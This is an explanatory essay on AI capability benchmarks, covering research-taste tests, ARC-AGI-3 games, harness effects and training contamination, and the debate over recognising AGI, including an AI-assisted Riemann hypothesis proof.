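Diminishing returns could produce a difference of this kind. Suppose an expert scores 50 points on a task after 20 hours of computation and 60 after 40, and each further doubling adds another 10. After 40 hours, a model with a multiplier of 2 scores 70, and one with a multiplier of 4 scores 80. The same improvement doubles the multiplier but raises the score by only a seventh. The multiplier is more useful to someone paying for the computation, but its growth does not show that the models' understanding of research suddenly began to grow five times as fast.

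### Choosing between proposals

Models look much weaker on *TASTE*, a benchmark with nearly the same name. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), working with Anthropic, had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research, then asked experienced researchers to rate them. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals, and a model has to pick the one in each pair that the researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time with as much reasoning as possible, and 48% with little. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree 77% of the time.

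The small number of pairs makes all these scores hard to interpret. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts. Fable 5's 60% is at the edge of that range. It was also the highest of several models' scores, which makes luck a more plausible explanation.

The human standard is uncertain too. Researchers' first ratings agreed with each other only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% when the raters discussed their scores, revised them and kept only those they were confident in. In the discussion of *TASTE* on LessWrong, one reader objected that the models had no such chance to talk and revise. The reply conceded this but defended giving the models more reasoning time instead. Neither argument resolves the problem that discussion can make people agree without making them right.

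### Whether research judgement is one ability

Two further benchmarks help to show where the training stops carrying over. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI research plans in political economy with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to choose better questions. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested agents on 20 real decisions from the records of biology laboratories. An agent sees the evidence the scientists had at the time and must choose the next step. Agents interpreted past experiments well but seldom chose the right next one. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 tied for first place, each meeting about 41% of the grading criteria.

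| Test | What the model has to do | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TasteVal* | Design and interpret a series of AI experiments | Reaching a good result with little computation | Opus 5.5 ahead of the best human attempts |
| *LabBench* | Choose one next step in a biology project | Matching what the laboratory decided | Best agents pass about 41% of criteria |
| Hall and Myers | Choose a question and design a study | Improving on a leading scholar's published work | Better designs, mostly not better questions |
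| *TASTE* | Choose the better of two safety proposals | Matching researchers' preferences | 60% at best, against an estimated 77% for people |
| LMCA | Rate conceptual arguments | Matching experts' scores | Behind human experts |

*TastyBench*, another attempt to measure research taste, offers a natural way to divide these. It classes experimental design and the analysis of results as "tactical taste", which it compares to choosing how to climb a mountain rather than which one to climb. Models appear strong at the tactical part and weak at choosing problems. Hall and Myers's results fit this division well, as does the contrast between *TasteVal* and *TASTE*.

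*LabBench* does not fit this pattern, because its agents choose the wrong approach even though the laboratory has already chosen the goal. This may be because they get only one attempt, whereas a model in *TasteVal* sees the outcome of each experiment and can recover from a bad choice. Models may also know less about laboratory work than about AI, but Reilly and colleagues found that a one-sentence hint was often enough to bring out the relevant knowledge, so their agents seem to have had trouble noticing which fact mattered. The scores are also low partly because Reilly and colleagues reworked any task that an AI solver passed too easily.

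The tests also define good judgement differently. *TasteVal* scores results, while *TASTE*, LMCA and *LabBench* score agreement with people. A model with better judgement than the raters would lose marks on those three whenever it disagreed with them. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. Models judge whether 1,099 real research proposals have sound methods, and most of the reference answers come from peer reviewers' comments. Models could therefore seem worse at judgement than at checkable tasks partly because judgement is often scored by agreement with experts rather than by whether the model is right. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because models also did poorly on *TastyBench*, where they predicted how quickly papers would gather citations, a measurable outcome but an imperfect sign of quality.

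Researchers could test whether a single ability explains these results by giving every benchmark to the same large group of models. If it does, an item-response model with one value of θ for each system would predict that system's results on every benchmark, whereas several separate abilities would make the rankings change from one benchmark to the next. The published results have too few models in common to settle the question. A single ability could still explain why Opus 5.5 beat the best human attempts on *TasteVal* but passed only about 41% of the criteria on *LabBench*, since *LabBench* may be the harder test.

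People already confuse designing experiments with choosing problems. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn gave the models the problems, so the models did not direct their own research in that sense. Hall and Myers nevertheless cite the three-month doubling as a claim that AI's "ability to self-direct research" now exceeds that of human experts.

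## Testing AI on games and puzzles it has never seen

A model that does badly on *LabBench* may have poor judgement, or it may know too little biology. The ARC-AGI benchmarks, which François Chollet began in 2019, are meant to take knowledge out of the comparison. They require only concepts that people have from early childhood, and the designers try to make every hidden task new. If this works, differences in score should mostly reflect how well a system learns.

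### Puzzles that need little knowledge

The concepts come from "core knowledge", a theory in developmental psychology. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmarks, lists four groups in its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026): objects that persist and collide, simple geometry such as symmetry, everyday physics such as falling and bouncing, and agents that pursue goals. The designers avoid letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things and conventions such as green for "go".

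Each task in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Here is a made-up puzzle in the same format, in which letters stand for colours, dots for empty cells and # for a grey floor.

```
Example 1             Example 2             Test

. . . .   . . . .     R . . .   . . . .     . . Y .   ? ? ? ?
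. G . . → . . . .     . . . . → . . . .     . . B . → ? ? ? ?
. . . .   . G . .     . . . .   R . . .     . . . .   ? ? ? ?
# # # #   # # # #     # # # #   # # # #     # # # #   ? ? ? ?
```

In the first example, the coloured cell could be moving down one row or falling until it lands. The second example eliminates the one-row rule, because the red cell moves down two rows. In the test, most people would put the blue cell on the floor and the yellow cell on top of it. But neither example has two coloured cells in one column, so the examples don't rule out yellow falling through blue. People assume that solid objects block each other, and a solver without that assumption would have no reason to prefer their answer.

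A language model receives such grids as rows of digits and must first find the objects in them. *Do LLMs have fluid intelligence?* describes a real puzzle with nine chambers separated by grey walls. Five contain a blue plus sign, two a red T and two a green Z. A person sees this layout at a glance. Even so, language models did better on ARC-AGI-1 than models built for images.

### How the early puzzles became familiar

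AI systems scored poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for about five years. The winner of a 2020 contest solved roughly 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Among language models, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024). In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC puzzles, so its scores reflected some practice as well as reasoning.

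ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with harder rules. People take about 300 seconds on a typical task, compared with 30 on the original puzzles. The best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24%, as *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports.

Hiding the test puzzles stops a model from memorising the answers, but it does not stop developers from training it on similar puzzles. A model can generate puzzles of the same type and solve them, and a program can check the solutions. The developers then train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of repetitions, a hidden puzzle is likely to be close to one the model has practised.

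The foundation believes this happened to both benchmarks, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence includes a reasoning transcript from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt didn't mention ARC or say which digit stood for which colour, yet the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", matching ARC's colour code. The model had almost certainly trained on ARC material, though the transcript doesn't show how much this raised its score.

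### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning.

In the game ls20, the player steers a block through a maze and has to change a pattern until it matches the one at the exit. A newcomer, who knows none of this, might press a key, see the block move, touch an odd symbol and notice that something has changed elsewhere on the screen. The first level is a wordless tutorial, which random actions win once in 355 attempts. Later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced, and the designers wanted random play to win them no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

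The foundation published 25 games and kept 110 hidden. It uses 55 of the hidden games, the semi-private set, to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk that the games will leak. The other 55 are for its annual contest, in which entries run offline. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and use different mechanics by design.

The designers also had a rule for novelty. Two games were probably too similar if a single program could play both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. This rule is similar to the program-length measures of distance described earlier, but more practical. Its threshold is lenient. Suppose two games each need a 100-line program, and 80 of those lines are the same. A combined program would need about 120 lines, which is 40% shorter than 200, so the games would still count as distinct.

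To check that people could solve the games, the foundation recruited 486 members of the public, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means only that at least two people solved each one, and a typical person may not be able to solve them all.

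### Scoring by the number of actions

A player who finishes a level gets a score based on how many actions it took:

level score = (h / a)²

where a is the player's number of actions and h is the human baseline. To find h, the foundation ranks the testers who completed the level and takes the one in the middle. An agent that uses 100 actions where this person used 10 scores 1%. There is a ceiling slightly above 100%, so one lucky shortcut cannot dominate the result. Later levels count for more: the sixth has six times the weight of the first. A game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels that the agent completed, and the final score is the average over all games.

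Squaring the ratio makes the score very sensitive to wasted moves. In a game with six levels, an agent that completes the first five at the human pace and then gets stuck scores 15/21, or 71%. An agent that completes all six but uses twice as many actions as the human on each scores only 25%. The formula also affects how fast progress appears to be, because halving the actions on every level quadruples the score, up to the ceiling.

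The baseline is stricter than average human performance, since it excludes testers who failed a level. But only actions in the game count, so a model can reason at any length between moves, or write a program to simulate the game, without losing points.

### From 0.5% to nearly 100%

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.5%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.4% and GPT-5.4 with 0.2%. Some much simpler systems had scored higher. In a 2025 preview contest with only three hidden games, a small neural network that learned which actions would change the screen scored 12.58%.

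In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The low score puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed and proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the failure to the harness.

The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. The harness also discarded the oldest part of the record when it exceeded 175,000 characters. One frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold at most 42 frames. People need about 50 actions for the sixth level of the game vc33, so a model playing that level would no longer be able to see its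 first moves by the time it finished.

OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with no change to its weights, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimated from the official game logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

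The Decoder reported that OpenAI's result beat Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. But OpenAI's score came from the public games, while Opus 5's was apparently its official score on the harder hidden games.

GPT-6 Astra came out in September. ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games with its standard harness and with a "Provider Adapter" that has the two memory features.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
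|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

With the standard harness, more reasoning before each move helped a lot, and it even lowered the cost because the model needed fewer moves. With the adapter, it made almost no difference, and TNW notes that Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none. This is probably because a model that keeps its earlier conclusions has less to work out on each turn. Scores this close to the maximum could also hide differences that would show up in harder games.

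With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that Astra described each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track them.

### Which score measures the model

The foundation originally planned to publish official scores without a special harness, reasoning that a future AGI would not need outside help with a new task. It had evidence that scores from a tailored harness could be misleading. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while working with three of the public games, and the foundation then tried it on the rest. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it.

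OpenAI's two settings are different, because nobody designed them for these games. Chollet accepted this in July, calling general settings "fair game" if all users of a developer's service can have them, according to The Decoder. He acknowledged that comparisons between developers might not be equal, but thought this acceptable if reports clearly stated the settings and costs. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

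The adapter score is better evidence of whether a system can learn an unfamiliar game. Human testers could remember their earlier reasoning, so a test that erases a model's reasoning after each move gives it a handicap they didn't have. The standard score has the advantage that every model is tested under the same conditions, but those conditions may hurt some models more than others.

TNW's headline overstates the harness's role by attributing the 99.9% to it and not to the model. Hacker News user intenex quotes OpenAI's estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored about 30% with the same kind of harness. If that estimate is right, most of the difference between 30% and 99.9% comes from the newer model.

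The results the foundation announced on 4 December show how much the ranking depends on the choice. The table combines those figures, taken from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), with the earlier ones.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | about 30% (OpenAI's estimate) |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
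| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

Fable 5.2 scores highest with the standard harness, well ahead of the model that got a perfect score with the adapter. Gemini 4 Argon trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 20 points with the standard harness but almost matches it with the adapter.

Scores on the public games are much weaker evidence. Developers can study these games and design a harness around them, and the foundation released a program that scores 100% on all 25 by replaying human moves. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3% to 85.1% inside a harness that had it write a program to predict how each game would respond. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, used a similar method with Claude models. They also used a second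 model to rerun games that had scored below 80 and kept the better result, which raises the average even if the second model is no more capable. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), which presents another agent of this type, acknowledges that only testing on the private games can show whether its tools have adapted to the public ones.

### What an offline system needed

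Entrants in the foundation's contest could not use commercial models. Their systems had to run offline on limited hardware, and prize-winners had to publish their code. Four teams passed 85% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in 2026. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, almost four times the previous year's best score. Tufa Labs won on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%, but the $700,000 grand prize for that benchmark remains unclaimed.

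*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one highly ranked entry that used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion weights. For ARC-AGI-3, the entry had to run on a single graphics card for nine hours. The model would take up about 350 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, a common format. Frieder removed some of its specialised sub-networks, stored the rest at about three bits per weight, and trained the compressed model to imitate the original.

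During a game, each agent tries a short series of actions to test a guess about the rules. It then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and any reusable code in files. The files remain available when the conversation becomes too long for the model, so they serve much the same purpose as the memory features in OpenAI's harness.

The system scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3. Both scores come from the leaderboards that entrants could see during the contest. The final ranking uses different tasks, so the ARC-AGI-3 score does not mean that the system beat Tufa Labs. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices rather than any single one.

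### Learning during the test and preparing for it

Frieder's system did not train its weights on the test games, so it stored anything it learned about a particular game in its notes. But one submission for each benchmark used weights already trained with reinforcement learning, so its score reflects both learning during the test and preparation by its developer.

In a more extreme example from *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026), Gemini 3.7 Flash, a smaller model, scored 96.42% on the public games after reading manuals that GPT-5.6 had written about them. The stronger model had done most of the discovery, but the score looks the same as if Flash had played without help.

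GPT-6 Astra had no such manuals for the hidden games. Unless the games leaked, it must have worked out their rules as it played, which is real learning within the test. It is unclear how it became so good at working out rules. OpenAI could have trained it on thousands of invented games with similar grids and controls. The foundation calls this "domain-specific overfitting" and tries to exclude it from the official leaderboard, but it cannot inspect a developer's training data. Nobody has reported a clue as direct as Gemini's colour names for Astra and ARC-AGI-3, but that is only weakly reassuring given what apparently happened to the two earlier benchmarks.

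Specialised preparation can go a long way on ARC-AGI-2. According to Faisal, a model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard. The model is thousands of times smaller than Frieder's and presumably can do little besides ARC puzzles. Its score is still higher than the 24% that won the contest a year earlier, though the two scores come from different sets of puzzles.

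Learning one game also differs from getting better at games in general. *Continual-ARC* (2026) tested whether an agent running on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, benefited from a stream of earlier tasks. On tasks it had seen before, the agent spent 37% less on ARC-AGI-2 and 13% less on ARC-AGI-3 than a copy with its memory wiped, but it saved nothing on new tasks. This is an important gap, because people who have played many video games usually pick up a new one faster. However, the experiment covered only one model and mostly simple methods of storing experience.

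The skill may not extend far beyond games on a grid either. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon on tasks for simulated and physical bodies, such as carrying objects and assembling furniture. In 14 of the 22 groups of tests, all three models solved fewer than half of the tests. Together they succeeded in 38% of attempts to transport objects and 11% of attempts to use tools. A model can therefore saturate ARC-AGI-3 and still fail at many things people find easy. These failures do not show that the models reason badly, because the tasks also require perception and fine control, which ARC-AGI-3 was designed to leave out.

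Astra also differs from the human testers in cost. Its best run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game if it played each of the 55 games once. The foundation paid its testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each one they solved, which comes to at most $21 a game. Under ARC Prize's definition, an AGI must learn skills as efficiently as a human. Astra meets that standard for the number of actions it takes but is too expensive to meet it on cost.

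ARC Prize called Astra's result meaningful progress, but its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as TNW reports. ARC Prize's main reason is that the benchmark is narrow. The games have a fixed format, predictable mechanics and definite goals, while real problems are often open-ended. ARC Prize had already said when it launched the benchmark that saturating it would not be proof of AGI.

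A benchmark can reveal a weakness without covering every ability that matters, so the foundation isn't necessarily moving the goalposts by introducing a new one. Scores below 1% in March showed that the systems, as tested, could not do something people could. A perfect score removes that evidence but leaves other abilities untested. The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas, not only applying known ones. That would bring the series closer to what Ruthenis said would satisfy him, the invention of a new scientific field.

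### ARC-AGI-3 and the board-game test

ARC-AGI-3 is probably the nearest thing to Ruthenis's board-game test that anyone has run on a large scale. It meets his requirement for a human comparison well, because ten people tried each game for the first time, with no more instruction than the models had. Ruthenis asked only that a model match an average beginner, and Astra, with its memory features, did better than the typical successful player on almost every level. People saw a coloured picture while the models read a grid of numbers, but this is more likely to have hurt the models than helped them.

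Ruthenis wanted games about as complex as chess, and those in ARC-AGI-3 are simpler. Testers who finished a game typically needed about eight minutes, including the time to discover the rules. A chess player can learn the rules in an afternoon and still choose bad moves years later. ARC-AGI-3 is harder than Ruthenis's test in one respect, since his players are told the rules before they begin. But a model could be excellent at discovering rules and still be weak at the long-range strategy chess requires.

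His requirement for distance from known games has not been met. The foundation uses its program-length rule only to compare its games with each other, and it relied on its designers to avoid similarities to existing video games. Neither check accounts for what a particular model has practised. If the foundation shared the hidden games with OpenAI, the company could compare them with Astra's training tasks, but the games would no longer be hidden from the developer. An independent auditor with access to both the games and the training tasks could compare them without showing the games to OpenAI, but would still have to decide how to measure similarity.

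## Telling an advanced pre-AGI system from a weak AGI

GPT-6 Astra solved unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the typical person who finished them, but ARC Prize declined to call it AGI. In a 2023 essay and discussion with its readers, Ruthenis had argued that such results could not settle whether a system is AGI, because nobody can tell a weak AGI from a very capable pre-AGI system just by watching what it does.

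### Why passing a test may prove little

Ruthenis claims that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. He compares it to Turing completeness, the property that lets a computer run any program if it has enough time and memory. A slow laptop has this property, but a simple pocket calculator lacks it no matter how fast it is. The equivalent in a mind is the ability to form new concepts and keep building further concepts on them for as long as memory allows. Ruthenis thinks almost every human can do this, but that people still fall short of superintelligence because their brains have limited resources and the ability cannot freely rewrite the rest of the mind.

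A system without this ability can still be very capable. It can learn thousands of specific methods during training and combine known concepts to solve problems that nobody has posed before. According to Ruthenis, it fails when a subject requires a concept it doesn't have, unless outside feedback, such as the results of trial and error, corrects it along the way.

Nobody can measure how far a test lies from what a system has learned, so an evaluator faces a dilemma. If the system passes a moderately hard test, it may have done so by interpolating. The evaluator could choose a test so remote from existing knowledge that interpolation cannot pass it. But a weak AGI performs at or below the human level, so it would probably fail that test too, as most people would.

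Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the missing measure of distance. By Bayes' rule, a pass changes the odds that a system is general as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(pass | general) / P(pass | not general)

Suppose a general system would pass a certain test 60% of the time. If the test requires a new concept, a pre-AGI system might pass only 2% of the time, and a pass would multiply the odds that a system is general by 30. If interpolation is enough, a pre-AGI system might pass 90% of the time, and a pass would lower those odds by a third. An evaluator who considers the two cases equally likely should expect a pre-AGI system to pass 46% of the time, so a pass would multiply the odds by only 1.3.

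So the argument shows only that most tests are weak evidence while we know so little about what they require, not that behaviour is worthless as evidence. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who debated the essay with Ruthenis, thought it should be possible to design tests that at least shift the odds significantly.

Psychologists have a related reason to distrust behaviour. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, recall a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs that contained people, including photographs they had never seen. Few would conclude that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people. In a more recent study, language models often gave news sources the same reliability ratings as human judges. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, the people tended to withhold judgement and the models answered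 confidently.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that matching outputs reveal nothing about the process behind them. Their own example suggests a weaker conclusion. Agreement on final answers hid the difference in process, but researchers found it by looking at more behaviour, namely how the models responded to uncertain cases.

### Whether there is a threshold

Ruthenis's evidence for a sharp threshold comes mostly from humans. He argues that if minds were only collections of special skills, we would often see an octopus do something that plainly worked and be unable to understand why. Instead, people can work out how any animal achieves what it does, and they have yet to meet anything in nature that they cannot model at all. But people might not notice a pattern they had no concepts for, which weakens this evidence. It also shows only that humans are far more general than other animals,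 and they could have become so gradually.

A commenter called cfoster0 replied that the threshold might exist but be very low. Even Rule 110, which updates each cell in a row of black and white cells based only on that cell and its two neighbours, is Turing complete. Perhaps some neural networks of the 1990s had already crossed the equivalent threshold for minds, and everything since has been a matter of scale. The commenter personally thought there was no such threshold left to cross. Logic, planning, strategy games and art had each seemed to require some core of general intelligence, until engineers managed each of them separately.

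Ruthenis answered that having a Turing-complete component is not enough for general intelligence. A mind must also apply that component to a large stock of concepts and learned methods, which takes a great deal of data to build. If general intelligence were simple and needed no such stock, he argued, the hand-written AI programs of the last century would have worked.

Shah accepted that universality, the ability to model anything, might be all-or-nothing. But he expected the quantities underneath it, such as how complex and general a system's learned methods are, to grow smoothly. He even thought the language models of 2023 might already be universal in this sense. Another reader illustrated the idea with a geometric series:

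a + ar + ar² + … = a / (1 − r)

When r is 0.5, the sum is 2a. It rises to 5a at 0.8, 10a at 0.9 and 100a at 0.99, and at r = 1 it has no limit. The threshold at 1 is real, but anyone tracking the sum would see it coming. If intelligence works like this, Ruthenis could be right that there is a threshold but wrong that it would arrive without warning.

Shah also proposed a way round the dilemma: developers could increase a system's resources slowly. A weak AGI just below human level would then move slightly above it and become able to pass tests that are too hard for interpolation. Ruthenis thought this could work in principle but saw many complications. He expected developers to keep training a system they had not recognised as general, and he thought the system would probably be very dangerous by the time its generality became visible. He therefore wanted tools that could detect generality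 inside a model before it showed in behaviour.

They disagreed about speed for the same reason. Ruthenis expected a general system to improve quickly by building on its own ideas, without waiting for experiments. He pointed to programs that predict protein shapes better than any method people had devised, which suggests that existing data contain answers people have missed. Shah replied that AI was already helping researchers build better AI, and he saw no reason for the new feedback loop to be much stronger than the existing ones. If Shah is right, crossing the threshold might barely show on a chart of AI progress.

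### The discovery test

Shah asked how Ruthenis knew that humans are generally intelligent. Ruthenis said he relied mainly on introspection, which he extended to other people, and on the theoretical comparison with Turing completeness. Shah would have cited the fact that humans do science. If doing science is good evidence of generality in humans, it should also be good evidence of generality in AI, which would make it a behavioural test.

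Ruthenis replied with a thought experiment in which developers train a model on everything people knew up to a date T₁. An evaluator lists the discoveries people made between T₁ and a later date T₂, and the model tries to make them itself.

If the interval is short, most of the thinking behind each discovery is probably already in the training data. Suppose a discovery combines an idea from physics with advanced knowledge of biology. Few people know both, so a biologist might have to work out the physics again from first principles, which takes concept formation. A language model has been trained on both literatures and may only need to connect them. The same discovery could therefore be evidence of generality in a person but not in a model.

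If the interval is long, such as 1940 to 2020, connecting known ideas will not be enough to pass. But hardly any human could make eighty years of discoveries either, so a weak AGI would fail too. Ruthenis accepted that some interval in between might work but doubted that anyone could find it.

He may be asking for more precision than the test needs. An evaluator could rank the discoveries by how many new concepts each one required and plot a system's success rate against that ranking. If Ruthenis is right, a pre-AGI system's success rate should drop to zero at the first discovery that needs a new concept, and more training shouldn't change that. If Shah is right, the rate should decline gradually, and better models should succeed at discoveries that need more new concepts. Historians would argue about the ranking, but a rough one would be enough to distinguish a sudden drop from a gradual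 decline.

Shah suggested removing a whole field from the training data instead. A developer could delete everything about complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, then give the model the problems that led people to invent it. This would partly solve the problem of distance, because the developer would know what the model had not seen. Removing every trace of the field would be hard, since ideas from complexity theory also appear in books on algorithms and cryptography. Success would be strong evidence of generality, but failure would mean little, because very few people could found a field.

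The strictest version of the test would use a model trained only on old texts, such as those written before 1940. That model could not have read about later discoveries unless a document was misdated or included a modern introduction. However, far less text survives from before 1940 than a frontier model normally trains on, so a failure might only reflect a lack of training data. Ordinary frontier models have already read about those discoveries, so they can be tested only on discoveries that nobody had made when their training ended.

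### The Riemann hypothesis

The most striking candidate came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that all the function's "nontrivial" zeros, the ones that matter for the primes, lie on a single line. The proof consists of 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, estimates that this is more Lean than people have ever written. The next day, a group of independent mathematicians used several proof checkers to confirm that the steps were valid.

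The model's training data probably ended no more than a year or two before the proof, so the interval was short. But people had been trying to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, and *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, as saying that only a week earlier forecasters had expected to wait until 2035. By that estimate, the proof arrived about nine years early. The calendar dates in Ruthenis's test are only a stand-in for the amount of thinking left to do, and in this case they are a poor one.

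Yudkowsky also argues that this proof answers an objection to earlier AI results, which is that AI may have solved only those of the thousands of open problems that happened to suit it. The Riemann hypothesis is well known, and people had named it in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Quattrociocchi and colleagues raised the objection about the Erdős problems, a long list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, some of which are open mainly because few people have tried them. They also cited Terence Tao's judgement that AI had solved such problems mostly by searching and recombining existing techniques.

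A famous problem can still be solved with known ideas, though. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result amazing but had heard of no new techniques or concepts in it. He compares it to IBM's Deep Blue beating the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which relied on brute force and carried over to little else. He wrote this two days after the announcement, when hardly anyone could have known what the proof contained. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge had tried to produce a readable version, but that it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

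The proof's length does not show whether it contains a new idea, though the length seems to support the comparison with brute force. At 50 pages a day, a reader would need almost 14 years to finish, but a first proof can be much longer than it needs to be. If mathematicians find a definition in it that helps with other problems, it will be much harder to argue that Claude only recombined what it had read.

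### Who did what

Alpöge and Claude worked together for months. Marcus describes a brilliant mathematician driving the process and believes current AI could not have found the proof alone. He quotes Christian Szegedy, a pioneer of AI for mathematics, who said Alpöge had "made all the right (life) choices at the right time". In an account Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge gives Claude more credit than Marcus does. He says he guided the approach at first, but "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

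The two accounts are compatible if Alpöge chose the approach and Claude did most of the work of carrying it out. Choosing the approach may well have been the part that needed a new idea. A single success by one pair cannot show how much either of them contributed. To find out, someone would have to give the same model to other strong mathematicians, and also let it work alone.

The collaboration does not meet the standard set by Ruthenis, who had said he would accept the invention of a new scientific field without human steering. It produced no new field, and a mathematician guided the work. But Marcus draws too strong a conclusion when he says that a real AGI would not have needed that guidance. That may be true of an AGI far above the human level, but a weak AGI would need plenty of help with the Riemann hypothesis, as would nearly every human mathematician.

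The table sets out what each position from the 2023 debate predicts, how it can account for the proof, and what would count against it.

| Position | What it predicts | How it accounts for the proof | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruthenis: a sharp threshold | Pre-AGI systems do very well where known concepts are enough or an outside check corrects them | Lean checked each step, so a pre-AGI system could have done it | Systems that gradually get better at forming new concepts |
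| Shah: smooth growth underneath | Partial results come before complete ones | Another step on a rising curve | Many abilities appearing together with no matching change in training or scale |
| cfoster0: no threshold left to cross | Abilities that seem to need generality fall one at a time | One more such ability | An ability that resists all progress, then arrives along with many others |

All three positions are consistent with the proof, so it is poor evidence for choosing between them. One detail slightly favours Shah's position. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that AI had already proved that the zeros are at most 3/8 away from the line. Mathematicians had previously known only that the distance is less than 1/2, and the hypothesis puts it at zero. If growth were smooth, we would expect a partial result before a complete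 one. But two results are little evidence of a trend, and a system could have crossed a threshold between them.

Marcus and Yudkowsky draw opposite lessons from the proof, but both expect its methods to generalise to problems where a computer can check the answer. Marcus stresses how little of the world is like that. The proof relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over years, and medicine and business have nothing similar. Yudkowsky stresses that attempts to build better AI can also be tested. They disagree about how much important work is checkable, and mathematical results cannot settle that.

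### One system, several verdicts

Even if everyone agreed about what GPT-6 Astra can do, they could still disagree about whether it is AGI, because the main definitions set different standards.

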